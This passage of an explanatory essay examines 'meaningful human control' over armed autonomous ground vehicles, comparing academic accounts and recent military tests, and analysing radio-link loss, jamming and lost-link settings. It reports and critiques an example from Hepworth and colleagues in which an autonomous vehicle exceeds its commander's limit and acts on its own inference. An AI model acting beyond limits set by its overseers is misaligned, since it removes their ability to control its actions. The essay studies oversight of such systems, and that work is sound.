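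Roff and Moyes could answer that none of this amounts to a judgement about the figure on the road. The comparison with the air strike supports them. Its planners picked a particular building, while the planners at the crossroads picked only a place and a kind of target, so the specific target depended on who turned up. A targeting process can give people control over an attack if someone in it chooses the specific target, but much less if nobody does.

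### Whether the gun responds to the right facts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, adapt the idea of guidance control from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. To be responsible for an action, a person must act through a decision-making process that responds to reasons, and the process must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to run into the street and help a stranger but be unable to do it, because their process does not respond to reasons well enough. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't really their own.

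The Delft account extends both conditions to people and machines acting together. The first becomes *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell this out by means of what would happen in other circumstances, following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the gun, the conditions come to this:

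1. If there were a civilian on the road, the system would register a civilian.
2. If there were no civilian on the road, the system would not register one.
3. If the humans' moral reasons were different, whether because of such a fact or because of something else, the system would behave differently to match.

Software that works with probabilities can qualify without being perfect if it is reliable enough for the purpose, though the account doesn't provide a figure for the reliability required.

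A well-known experiment with photographs shows why correct results aren't enough. A program learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it very well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The gun at the crossroads has the same defect. Suppose the figure was an enemy soldier and the handcart was full of ammunition. The gun hit a lawful target, but it still fails the tracking condition because it would also have fired at a villager of the same shape coming from the same direction.

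The second condition, *tracing*, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. The standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly but is responsible for the crash because he decided to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand, as far as they can, that a system will let them do what they ought to do. In the crossroads example, the outcome can be traced to the commander, who knew about the villagers and gave the order anyway. If the manufacturer had concealed a fault in the recognition software, the outcome might be traced to the manufacturer instead.

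The gun probably meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, and since both are necessary, it is not under meaningful human control. The tapped approval also fails if the operator would have approved any target, so being "in the loop" is not enough on this account.

The account also doesn't always require a person in the loop. A much better gun that reliably held its fire for villagers, surrendering soldiers and the commander's own men could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. Article 36 would still reject it. In the group's view, the law of armed conflict is addressed to humans and requires a human judgement about each attack, and a machine cannot meet that requirement by performing well. The two accounts agree about the current gun, but they would disagree more with every improvement in recognition software.

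On the Delft account, the reasons that the system tracks need not be the operator's. They may belong to a designer, a legislator or somebody else in the chain, so a weapon could refuse an operator's command and still be under human control. A gun could also faithfully track a commander's wish to drive the villagers off the road, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad ends. Their account does require the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, but people can disagree about which reasons are relevant.

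### Changing the road as well as the gun

The accounts so far deal mostly with people and machines. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) also consider the weapon's surroundings. Because these surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, its user is unsure of the target. They conclude that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. They recommend combining three kinds of measures to achieve this.

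Some measures restrict the weapon. At the crossroads, the army could allow the gun to fire only at vehicles, limit each order to an hour, narrow the arc of fire or make the gun switch itself off after a fault. Others change the environment. The army could close the road with a barrier, give the villagers another way to the well, or use the gun only where no civilians are present. A curfew does this poorly if half the village hasn't heard of it. The remaining measures concern the interaction between human and machine, such as giving the operator a single picture to watch and enough time to stop a shot.

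This approach is the most useful for a commander because it suggests practical steps. It also shows that watching a screen is only one way to exercise control, and perhaps not the best. If an operator can't tell a villager from a soldier at 500 metres, using the vehicle on an empty road would help more than improving the stop button.

But some of the measures work against the reason for sending the vehicle. A barrier needs soldiers to guard it, in a place where the army wanted to avoid having them. A gun that fires only at vehicles is of little use against an enemy who comes on foot. Boulanin and colleagues also say that ethical concerns may require further limits on weapons designed or used against people, so even fencing off a crossroads well might not be enough.

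### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose dropping the word "control". They argue that close human control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. It slows decisions and requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. It also differs from how Western armies say they run their own soldiers. Under "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines similarly. They credit Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. Devitt's version used "advance control directives", instructions for future situations modelled on the ones patients leave for their doctors.

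Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story about an unarmed ground vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle proposes, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The vehicle is already partway round when the commander gets the news and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, although they acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its limit.

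The comparison with human soldiers is partly sound, because a lieutenant who loses radio contact is still under command, and nobody expects a colonel to approve each step of a patrol. But a lieutenant, unlike a machine, has a personal legal duty to refuse an unlawful attack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They replace it with the commander's confidence in a machine that has proved reliable in tests and training.

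The example is also much more troubling if the vehicle is armed. Suppose the order at the crossroads limits fire to a marked area, the link fails, and a person is passing just outside the line. A weapon that applied the ambulance's reasoning might fire because it inferred that the commander would want this person stopped. The commander can approve a detour halfway through, while the vehicle can still turn back, but cannot call back a bullet. The American directive is stricter here, since it requires the weapon to break off or request operator input. An army could adopt mission command and also forbid machines to relax any limit on the use of force. But control would then depend mostly on the limits humans had set, much like the control that the proposal is meant to replace.

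Hepworth and colleagues argue against a fairly strict version of control, a supervisory relationship with "direct oversight and intervention". Several other accounts require less. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" intervention to mean anything from a tiny fraction of a second to days, depending on the weapon and the context, and under the Delft account humans can have meaningful control without live supervision.

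### Different verdicts on the same night

The table applies the accounts to the two crossroads cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because none of these writers discussed either case.

| Account | The gun fires under the dusk order | The operator taps "approve" without looking | What would most improve matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Not controlled, since nobody judged this attack | Not controlled | A fresh human judgement for each attack |
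| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably not controlled, for lack of information | Not controlled | Good evidence that only enemy soldiers use the road |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not controlled, since the gun would also fire at a villager | Not controlled, if the operator would approve anybody | A system that reliably holds fire when it should |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Not enough control as ordered | Doubtful, since the supervision is nominal | Tighter limits and a road without civilians |
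| Ekelhof | Depends on the planning before dusk | Depends on who had already identified the target | Better work by the staff |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Possibly under command, if the order was clear and the army had tested the gun for this task | Of minor importance beside the commander's order | Clearer orders and more testing |

Four of the six accounts find fault with the dusk order, but for different reasons, so an army's remedy would depend on which account it followed. Removing the villagers could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, and would largely satisfy Boulanin and colleagues. It would not satisfy Roff and Moyes, who would still want somebody to decide on each attack. It might not satisfy the Delft account either, because the gun would still fire at an enemy soldier with both hands in the air.

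### Whether the phrase is too vague

Critics say that the phrase is too disputed to guide anybody. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that can all endorse the principle while disagreeing about what it requires. State X thinks that a human must approve each action. State Y requires only that a human can oversee the weapon and veto what it does. State Z believes that programming the weapon is enough. At the crossroads, State X would forbid the dusk order, State Y would allow it if the operator had a stop button, and State Z would allow it even if no operator was watching.

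It is unclear what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR's *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* found that Article 36's original phrase ended with "over individual attacks", but that others were leaving this out. Without it, the phrase might refer to whole weapon systems or to their critical functions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The scope of a ban on such weapons would therefore depend on what the phrase means.

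Horowitz and Scharre warned that an undefined phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only seems to resolve the issue. Twelve years after Article 36's paper, Liu and Xu, in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), still found no universally accepted definition.

Article 36 replies that critics who focus on the word "meaningful" miss the point, because the phrase was supposed to start a discussion about which kind of human control is necessary. Crootof goes further and suggests that the imprecision may be a strength. Governments often agree on a general principle first and argue about its content later, as when they accepted a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. The law on weapons already works this way. Its bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering settle the extreme cases but leave the cases in between open to dispute. For example, when campaigners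 said that landmines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States answered that mines that disarm themselves are not.

The record in Geneva gives this reply some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations stressed the importance of human control, including many that had not explicitly endorsed a requirement of meaningful human control. This had some value because the governments agreed on little else, but they agreed more on the topic than on a rule. Several states told the 2015 meeting that the concept of meaningful human control was "too vague, subjective and unclear", and the negotiators later adopted different wording.

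The conditions can be made specific, which is the better answer to the critics. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, start with the quality of human involvement, which they connect with training and design. For the crossroads, an army could set much more detailed conditions, such as limiting the gun to one road for one hour, forbidding it to fire at anyone too far away for the operator to tell a handcart from a weapon, and requiring the operator to say aloud what is on the screen before each burst. An inspector could check afterwards whether each condition was met.

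Crootof rightly points out that definitions tend to shift the dispute to their own terms, so that states would argue about "informed decisions" and "sufficient information" instead of "meaningful". But those disputes are easier to settle. A court could hear evidence on whether the operator had enough information about the handcart, while it would have a much harder time deciding whether the control was meaningful.

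Crootof also proposes that a definition of meaningful human control must not weaken the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, or put soldiers and civilians at greater risk for the sake of more control. A rule that favoured a piloted bomber over a precision-guided missile would be perverse if the missile would harm fewer civilians. At the crossroads, an operator with a blurred thermal picture might shoot more villagers than a cautious system that held its fire in every doubtful case, and Crootof's proposal would then count against a rule that required the operator to decide. Those who think the law requires human judgement would not accept giving it up to reduce civilian deaths. In this case an army might be able to avoid that choice by letting the software block a shot but leaving the decision to fire with the operator.

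## How a person can control a gun on an uncrewed vehicle

An army can divide the work of an attack between a person and software in several ways. For example, software can block doubtful shots while an operator does the firing. Most of what armies have tried falls into five arrangements: remote control, software-aided aiming with a human firing, per-target approval, supervised operation and pre-authorised engagement. They differ in what the person sees, what the person decides and what the software decides.

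They also differ in how late somebody can still stop the shot, for example if the operator at the crossroads suddenly realises that the figure with the handcart is a villager. This is a good thing to ask an army spokesperson about, because the answer is a time rather than a general description. But the operator can stop the shot only if the radio link works and they notice the mistake, and an army can't count on either.

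### Remote control

Under remote control, a distant operator aims and fires the weapon through a video and data link. The operator sees pictures from the vehicle's cameras, and perhaps from a drone, and decides where to look, what the shapes on the screen are, and whether and when to shoot. The software steadies the picture and turns the gun as the operator directs, but it plays no part in choosing the target. After pressing the trigger, the operator can cut the burst short but cannot stop the first round, because a heavy machine-gun bullet covers 500 metres in less than a second.

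Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes an early experiment in which the US Army turned four refurbished M113s, tracked personnel carriers designed around 1960, into robots. It also gutted two Bradleys, which are heavier infantry fighting vehicles, and made them into control vehicles. The soldiers seem to have stayed under cover while the four robots scouted, called for indirect fire (artillery or mortars) and then attacked targets themselves. Jeff Langhout, the director of the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said the robots used direct fire when human decision-makers directed them to.

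"Directed" could describe a gunner in a Bradley who aimed at a target and pressed the trigger, or a commander who told a robot to attack and left the rest to the machine. Osborn mentions that soldiers can operate such vehicles remotely, which makes the first reading more likely, but doesn't say who aimed or how many targets and shots there were.

The robots' calls for indirect fire matter as much as their own guns. A robot that reports a target to an artillery battery helps cause an explosion without firing, and controlling the robot's gun does not give a person control over the battery.

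The Army had reasons to move beyond remote control. It had one control vehicle for every two robots, which is a lot of crewed armour for so few robots. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led development of the next ground vehicles, wanted soldiers to concentrate on how to fight, "as opposed to how you want to control vehicles". Osborn reports that one operator might eventually run a small fleet with the help of AI. But one person can't aim four guns at once, so an army that wants to use fewer operators has to give software some of the gunner's work.

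### Software-aided aiming with a human trigger

Some software helps a person aim, such as ATLAS, the US Army's aid for gunners in crewed vehicles, and the tracking software on Ukraine's Zmiy Droid. It searches the camera picture for shapes that look like targets, marks them, and can keep the gun pointed at one of them as it moves. The person sees the ordinary video with the marks on top. The person still decides whether a marked shape is an enemy and whether to fire, and can ignore the marks and shoot at something else. The software determines which shapes are marked and exactly where the barrel points.

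The gunner's last chance to stop is just before pressing the trigger, or sometimes a fraction of a second after. Some tank computers delay the shot until the barrel lines up with the sight, and the gunner can prevent it by releasing the trigger before then.

Software that finds targets and steadies the aim changes the gunner's task in an important way, even though a human still pulls the trigger. A gunner who searches a hillside unaided has to form some idea of what is there before shooting at any of it. With the software, the gunner starts from a box around one part of the picture and only has to decide about what is inside it. This can be an advantage, because the software may find a man in a hedge whom a tired gunner would miss, and steadier aim means fewer stray rounds.

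The Army wanted ATLAS to make gunners at least three times as fast. Gunners would have as long as before to examine each target if all the time saved came from the search, but less if some of it came from the examination. The threefold figure is compatible with both, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the human decision.

### Per-target approval

In per-target approval, the software proposes a target and the weapon fires only after a human operator approves that target. The operator typically sees an image, a label such as "vehicle" and a position on a map, and answers yes or no. The operator can reject a bad proposal but may never find out what the software left out. After approval, nobody can stop the attack unless the weapon takes time to arrive and can still be called off.

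DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, tried this arrangement with four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. Campbell and Slayton (2026) describe the test in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*. One vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited behind. Halfway up, it detected a potential target and stopped. Two of the others moved forward to support it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away.

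A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), describes a test in which one operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. The lead vehicle identified the potential target by itself and waited for instructions. It carried a small drone that could inspect the target or deliver explosives. A human controlled the launch of the simulated rocket. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said the vehicles do all the moving and detecting on their own but do not fire until a human orders it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* likewise reports that a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

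That rule is much clearer than "when directed by human decision-makers", and there is no sign that DARPA broke it. But the technology under test was mainly for driving. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the RACER programme, which supplied the vehicles, produced software for driving off-road, at speed and without GPS. The reported engagement also ended in approval to fire, on a military range with no villagers present. A test in which the lead vehicle stopped for a forester's truck and the operator refused to fire would be more informative. DARPA could include that situation in the test it plans for December, which is meant to collect soldiers' opinions.

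### Supervised operation

In supervised operation, the software selects targets and fires on its own, while an operator watches and decides only whether to stop it. The operator sees what the gun is tracking and, if the system is carefully designed, a warning that it is about to fire.

To prevent the gun from firing, the operator must stop it before the system's warning ends, so a five-second warning leaves five seconds to look, understand and press the button. If the system gives no warning, the operator may not be able to stop the gun until after the first burst.

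Outsiders can find it hard to tell supervised operation from per-target approval. The US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade ran a trial called Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, explains that soldiers planned digital routes and sent self-driving trucks to blast a way through obstacles. A turret called Edda, mounted on a Ford F-250 pickup, protected the trucks against small drones, which it tracked by sound and sight. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) reports that the turret used a 12-gauge shotgun and "shredded two targets as they flew overhead". The Texas company 9 Mothers supplied the turret, and the Maryland company Forterra made the pickups self-driving.

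Allums writes that the turret has a "human-authorized effector", an effector being the part that does the damage. Allums also describes the truck shooting down drones "within seconds", and quotes Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, on "autonomous" defences against drones. These descriptions are compatible with two kinds of control. A soldier may have approved each drone as a target (per-target approval), or may have authorised the turret to fire and then let it shoot at whatever flew over (supervised operation). Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, takes the phrase "human-authorized effector" to mean that people stayed in charge of critical decisions. That is a natural reading, but Allums doesn't specify whether the human authorised each target or only the turret's use.

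There is a good case for supervised operation against drones. A shotgun doesn't reach much further than 100 metres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than four seconds. An operator could approve a single drone as it approached, but would struggle with three at once. The target is also a machine, which lowers the stakes, and the American directive therefore exempts this kind of supervised defence from senior review. The case is much weaker against people on foot, who approach slowly.

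### Pre-authorised engagement

In pre-authorised engagement, a person sets the area, period and types of target beforehand, and the software decides everything within those limits, including whom to shoot. The person makes these choices using a map and any scouting reports, possibly hours before a target appears. Since nobody has to see the target, there may be no chance for anyone to stop the shot based on what they know about that target. Someone may still be able to end the whole mission if the weapon can receive the order.

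A vehicle in a recent exercise came fairly close to this arrangement without using a gun. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* reports that one self-driving vehicle, the ULTRA, laid XM204 munitions to form a defensive belt of obstacles. The XM204 is an anti-vehicle weapon related to the anti-tank mine. If it goes off by itself when a vehicle comes near, people decide where to lay the belt, for how long, and with what settings. The ULTRA may be miles away when a munition explodes.

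Minefields work this way too, and armies make them less dangerous with fences, maps and timers. A gun on a tracked vehicle is harder to fence off because it can move, although its commander can order it to stay where it is.

### The handcart under each arrangement

Under the order at the crossroads, the commander authorised the shooting in advance and the operator also had a stop button. The table separates these two arrangements. In every row, the figure with the handcart is a villager, the radio link works, and the operator spends the crucial ten seconds looking at the drone's pictures instead of the gun's.

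| Arrangement | What happens in those ten seconds | Last moment to save the villager |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Nothing, because nobody is aiming the gun | When the operator presses the trigger |
| Software-aided aiming | The software marks the figure and the gun may follow it, but it does not fire | When the operator presses the trigger |
| Per-target approval | A request for approval waits on the screen | When the operator taps "approve" |
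| Supervised operation with a five-second warning | The warning runs out and the gun fires | The end of the five seconds |
| Pre-authorised engagement with nobody watching | The gun fires | Whenever somebody could last have cancelled the whole order, without knowing about this villager |

Under remote control, aided aiming or per-target approval, the gun does not fire until somebody acts. An inattentive operator therefore does the villager no harm, but a hasty one can still kill the villager.

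One vehicle can also move between the rows in a single night. A ship's crew can switch a Phalanx gun to its automatic mode when missiles are approaching, and an army could build a similar switch into a tracked vehicle's gun. So an assurance about a vehicle is worth little unless it covers every mode soldiers are allowed to use.

### When the vehicle that finds the target has no gun

In most of these examples, the camera and the gun are on the same vehicle, and one operator is responsible for both. The British Army's exercises in Kenya separated the camera from the gun. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) describes how two Gereons, small tracked vehicles from ARX Robotics, joined the Army's 4 Brigade for Exercise Haraka Storm. They worked with the 1st Battalion of the Duke of Lancaster's Regiment and the Light Dragoons. According to ARX, the system identified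 targets and sent the information to ASGARD, the Army's AI-enabled targeting network. The battalion also used a Gereon as a sentry to watch a supply route.

Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, describes the Gereons as forward scouts linked to ASGARD and to HX-2 drones, which fly to a target and explode on it. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *RAPSTONE*, reports that the first Gereons Britain ordered also come equipped for surveillance.

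ARX has published more about who decided what in the previous year's exercise, before the link to ASGARD. Soldier's *UGVs put to the test*, from the British Army's magazine, explains that an anti-tank platoon of the Royal Regiment of Scotland used a Gereon while playing the enemy. The target was an imitation armoured vehicle, according to Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm*. The account in ARX Robotics' *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), a German brochure, fits the six steps of an attack quite neatly:

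1. **Find.** A Gereon stood beyond the front line, up to 12 kilometres from its operator, and watched the route that the enemy would probably take. It could stay there for more than 48 hours.
2. **Identify.** When it detected a vehicle, its software automatically classified the threat.
3. **Track.** It sent precise positions and live video to the command system.
4. **Select.** In the command post, the commander saw the Gereon's images and data together with a strike recommendation from decision-support software, and decided to attack.
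5. **Engage.** The headquarters launched an HX-2. On the way, the drone received the target's current position and fresh images from the Gereon to help it recognise the target.
6. **Assess.** The Gereon confirmed the hit.

ARX reports that all 15 missions succeeded, each within a few minutes, in difficult weather and varying light. That is impressive, but it shows only that the chain can hit what the commander wants to hit, not what it would do if it encountered a truck full of villagers.

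ARX calls the arrangement "man-in-the-loop", and it looks like per-target approval because a commander decided on the attack. Before that decision, software classified the vehicle and recommended the strike. After it, the drone had to find the approved target again, and ARX lists autonomous flight and autonomous target confirmation among its features. If an ambulance had parked next to the target while the drone was in the air, the commander's approval would not have guaranteed that the drone hit the right vehicle.

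The last moment to stop the attack therefore depends on whether anyone kept watching the Gereon's video and could turn the drone away. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes more than three and a half minutes to cover 12 kilometres, which leaves far more time to reconsider than there is after firing a bullet. A slow weapon can thus leave more room for human control than a gun under direct remote control, but only if someone has a way to abort the attack. The brochure doesn't mention one.

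A public assurance that humans control a vehicle's weapons can be true and still leave out the software's part in picking out targets. An unarmed Gereon has no weapons, so a minister could truthfully say that a human controls every weapon on it, even if its software picked out the vehicle that a drone then destroyed. ARX also offers the Gereon as a platform for machine guns, grenade launchers and launch tubes for exploding drones.

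To judge how much control people had over such an attack, an investigator would have to trace the target through the network and find out who saw the actual pictures, who saw only a label or a symbol on a map, and who could still have called the attack off. Suppose the commander had sent an unarmed scout to the crossroads. At ten past two, its software labels the handcart a supply vehicle. An officer twelve kilometres away sees a red symbol on a road that enemy soldiers use, with a recommended drone beside it, and approves the target. A human has approved it, but nobody who knows about the well in the village has seen the picture.

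ASGARD adds more steps in which this can happen. *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) gives the sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. AI helps identify and rank targets, then suggests weapons, so much of the work is done before anyone reaches the "decide" step. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) quotes a write-up of a trial in Estonia in which the network passed targets to a system called PRIISM for "legal review, collateral damage estimates, and weapon-to-target matching". The quotation doesn't specify how much of that work people did. This matters because estimating harm to civilians is part of the proportionality judgement that, in the ICRC's view, the law leaves to humans.

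The same briefing cites a newspaper report that ASGARD has a human in the loop for now but could technically run without human oversight. If so, the Army has chosen to require human approval for each target in this network, and it could drop that rule without designing a new system.

### Ten times faster

According to ARX, its vehicles made the Army's "sense-decide-effect" process ten times faster in Kenya in 2026. CPM Defence Network's *ARX Robotics integriert UGV in ASGARD* (2026), which carries the company's statement in German, applies the factor of ten to the whole process and adds that decision times became much shorter. Neither this statement nor West's article gives the times before and after or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

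The British Army has made tenfold claims about other effects of ASGARD. It said in 2025 that the system would make it ten times more lethal over ten years. In June 2026 its head, General Sir Roly Walker, said that a corps would be able to hit ten times as many targets in a day, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026). The Army has been vaguer about speed. Walker said in 2025 that what took hours now takes minutes, and a senior officer told journalists that a process of hours or even days now takes "seconds or minutes". Most of those gains would be much more than tenfold, so ARX was probably comparing the Gereon with something other than the Army's old methods.

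A tenfold gain in speed limits the time left for human review. Suppose the old process took 60 minutes, including 5 minutes for an officer to examine the pictures, and the new one takes 6. If the officer still takes 5 minutes, only one minute remains for everything else, including the drone's flight. More generally, review can last as long as before only if it took up less than a tenth of the old process, because the other steps take time too. If it used to take up a fifth, it must now take at most half as long.

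The gain in speed could still be harmless. If most of the hour went on radio calls, copying coordinates and waiting for an officer to return to the desk, ASGARD could remove those delays without shortening the review. Speed can also help the reviewer, because a picture from ten seconds ago is a better guide to who is on the road than one from ten minutes ago. A Gereon that has monitored the same road for two days might also show that the handcart goes to the well every night. David Roberts, who runs ARX's British arm, told West that the aim is to give soldiers "better information earlier and faster".

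Walker's claim about the number of targets is harder to reconcile with careful review. A headquarters that approves 20 targets in 24 hours, one after another, has 72 minutes for each. At 200 targets, it has just over 7 minutes for each, unless the Army adds more reviewers. Walker also said that ASGARD had cut a corps's planning cycle from 72 hours to one, and joked that he didn't know what the staff would do with the other 71. The staff could spend some of those hours checking targets, but Walker added that only the supply of munitions really limits the number of strikes, which suggests that the time would go to more strikes instead.

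In Parallel Parliament's *Army* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard also stresses speed, saying that ASGARD links reconnaissance and strike "at machine speed". Drone Wars UK concludes that people in such a system rubber-stamp what the machine produces. The exercises don't show whether this is true. The Army could help settle the question by publishing how long its officers looked at each proposed target in Kenya and how many they rejected.

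## Delay, jamming and the loss of the radio link

Even a careful officer with plenty of time can't control a gun that no longer receives commands. Under remote control and per-target approval, a person's decision has to reach the vehicle before the gun can fire. Under supervised operation, an order to stop has to arrive before the shot. Only pre-authorised engagement works without a link, because the vehicle already has its orders. A government's promise that a human will *always* control the weapon therefore depends on the radio link and on what the gun does when that link fails.

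### Why ground vehicles lose contact

A ground vehicle's antenna may be only a metre or so above the ground, so a hill, a row of houses or a line of trees can block a signal that would usually reach a small aerial drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister better known as "Flash", considers communication the hardest problem with these machines. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he explains that a vehicle that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. Even a short break can take it out of the fight, however good its weapon is.

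Operators were losing contact with ground robots before the war in Ukraine. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that his team regularly lost contact with the robot around buildings and ditches. This was the team's most common cause of failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

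In Ukraine, the enemy also tries to break the link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the vehicle uses, so its receiver can't pick out the operator's commands. Rivero adds that Ukrainian operators also suffer from "electronic fratricide", or interference with their radios from their own side's equipment.

Every alternative to ordinary radio has weaknesses. Hills interfere less with Starlink because its satellites are overhead, but a terminal needs GPS to find its own position and connect. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, trees and jamming make the connection unreliable, and heavy jamming can cut it completely. Rivero reports that the terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. The link can therefore carry a command to fire even when the operator can't see who is in front of the gun.

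Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic cable, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the cable limits how far the vehicle can go and that an explosion or rough ground can sever it. According to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025), Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology incubator, tested seven models of ground vehicle with such cables, and the vehicles withstood the jamming but stalled when the cables caught on debris and plants. An army can also relay the signal through a drone overhead, but the link lasts only while the drone keeps operating.

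Units therefore combine several links. According to razomua.media's *Ukrainian ground robot destroys Russian MT-LB in combat*, the Droid TW 12.7 uses Starlink, the mobile-phone standard LTE and a mesh network, in which radios relay messages to one another. Having three links helps most if they fail for different reasons, but parking the vehicle under wet trees next to a strong jammer could weaken all of them at once.

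### What can change in a second, or in ten minutes

Even a working link has some delay, because the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to travel back. Suppose the two together take one second. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second moves

1.4 m/s × 1 s = 1.4 m

in that time. An operator who aims at the figure on the screen would then probably miss, and might hit somebody walking alongside. Software that keeps the gun on a moving target can correct for this, which is one reason armies want it.

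The delay also affects stopping. With a one-second delay, a gun that fires 500 rounds a minute fires about eight more rounds after the operator decides to stop. Under supervised operation, the same delay reduces a five-second warning to four seconds.

A longer break causes a different problem. In ten minutes without contact, the same person walks

1.4 m/s × 600 s = 840 m.

The vehicle's link failed for eleven minutes earlier in the week, long enough for a person to walk 924 metres. The cameras at the crossroads have a range of about 600 metres, so everybody on the screen when the link failed could have left, and people who had been out of sight could have taken their places. A woman who was at home in the village, 900 metres away, with an empty water tank when the picture froze could have been standing at the junction when it came back.

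This matters most for approvals that the gun hasn't yet carried out. Suppose the operator correctly identifies an enemy soldier and approves the target, but a wall hides the soldier and the link fails before the gun has a clear shot. Ten minutes later, an upright figure appears on the same stretch of road. The operator approved an attack on a particular soldier, but the software may have stored only a position and a shape, in which case it will shoot whoever is there if it carries out the approval now.

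Continuous tracking solves part of this problem. If the camera has tracked the soldier without a break, the gun is still aimed at the right person, but that person may since have dropped the rifle and raised both hands. An army could also make approvals expire. If it tolerates seven metres of movement between the operator's last look and the shot, an approval to fire at someone walking should lapse after five seconds. The limit would have to be much shorter for a target that is running or driving.

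A partial loss of the radio link may be more dangerous than a complete one. If the video freezes but commands still get through, an operator who hasn't noticed can fire based on an image that is minutes old. Designers can guard against this by time-stamping each frame and blocking the trigger when the latest frame is too old.

### What the vehicle does when contact breaks

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle and its weapon are set to do when contact with the operator breaks. Somebody has to choose it beforehand, because the operator can't send new instructions while the link is down. The driving and the gun need separate settings. If a vehicle is said to "stop" when it loses contact, that may mean only that it stops moving, and the gun may still be able to fire.

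| Behaviour | What happens at the crossroads | What remains of the assurance | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, gun locked | The vehicle stays where it is and enemy soldiers can walk past | The gun cannot fire without a human | An open road, and a vehicle the enemy can destroy or capture |
| Return, gun locked | The vehicle drives itself back in the dark | The same for the gun, but nobody controls the driving | The army gives up the position, and the vehicle may get stuck or run into somebody |
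| Keep driving, gun locked | The vehicle carries on to its next planned position | The same as for returning | The vehicle can't defend itself on the way |
| Gun stays active | The gun fires at whoever fits the stored profile until six in the morning | Only the order given at dusk, which nobody can now cancel | Low for holding the road, but the gun may hit the commander's own soldiers |

If a gun locks when the radio link is lost, strictly speaking nobody controls it, because the operator can't fire it. An army that locks its guns should therefore promise that the weapon will never fire without a human decision. This is more accurate than saying a human is always in control, and it covers what nearby villagers care about.

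In the last row, losing the link changes the control arrangement. An operator with a stop button supervises the gun while the link works. When the link breaks, the gun is under pre-authorised engagement, even if no officer chose that.

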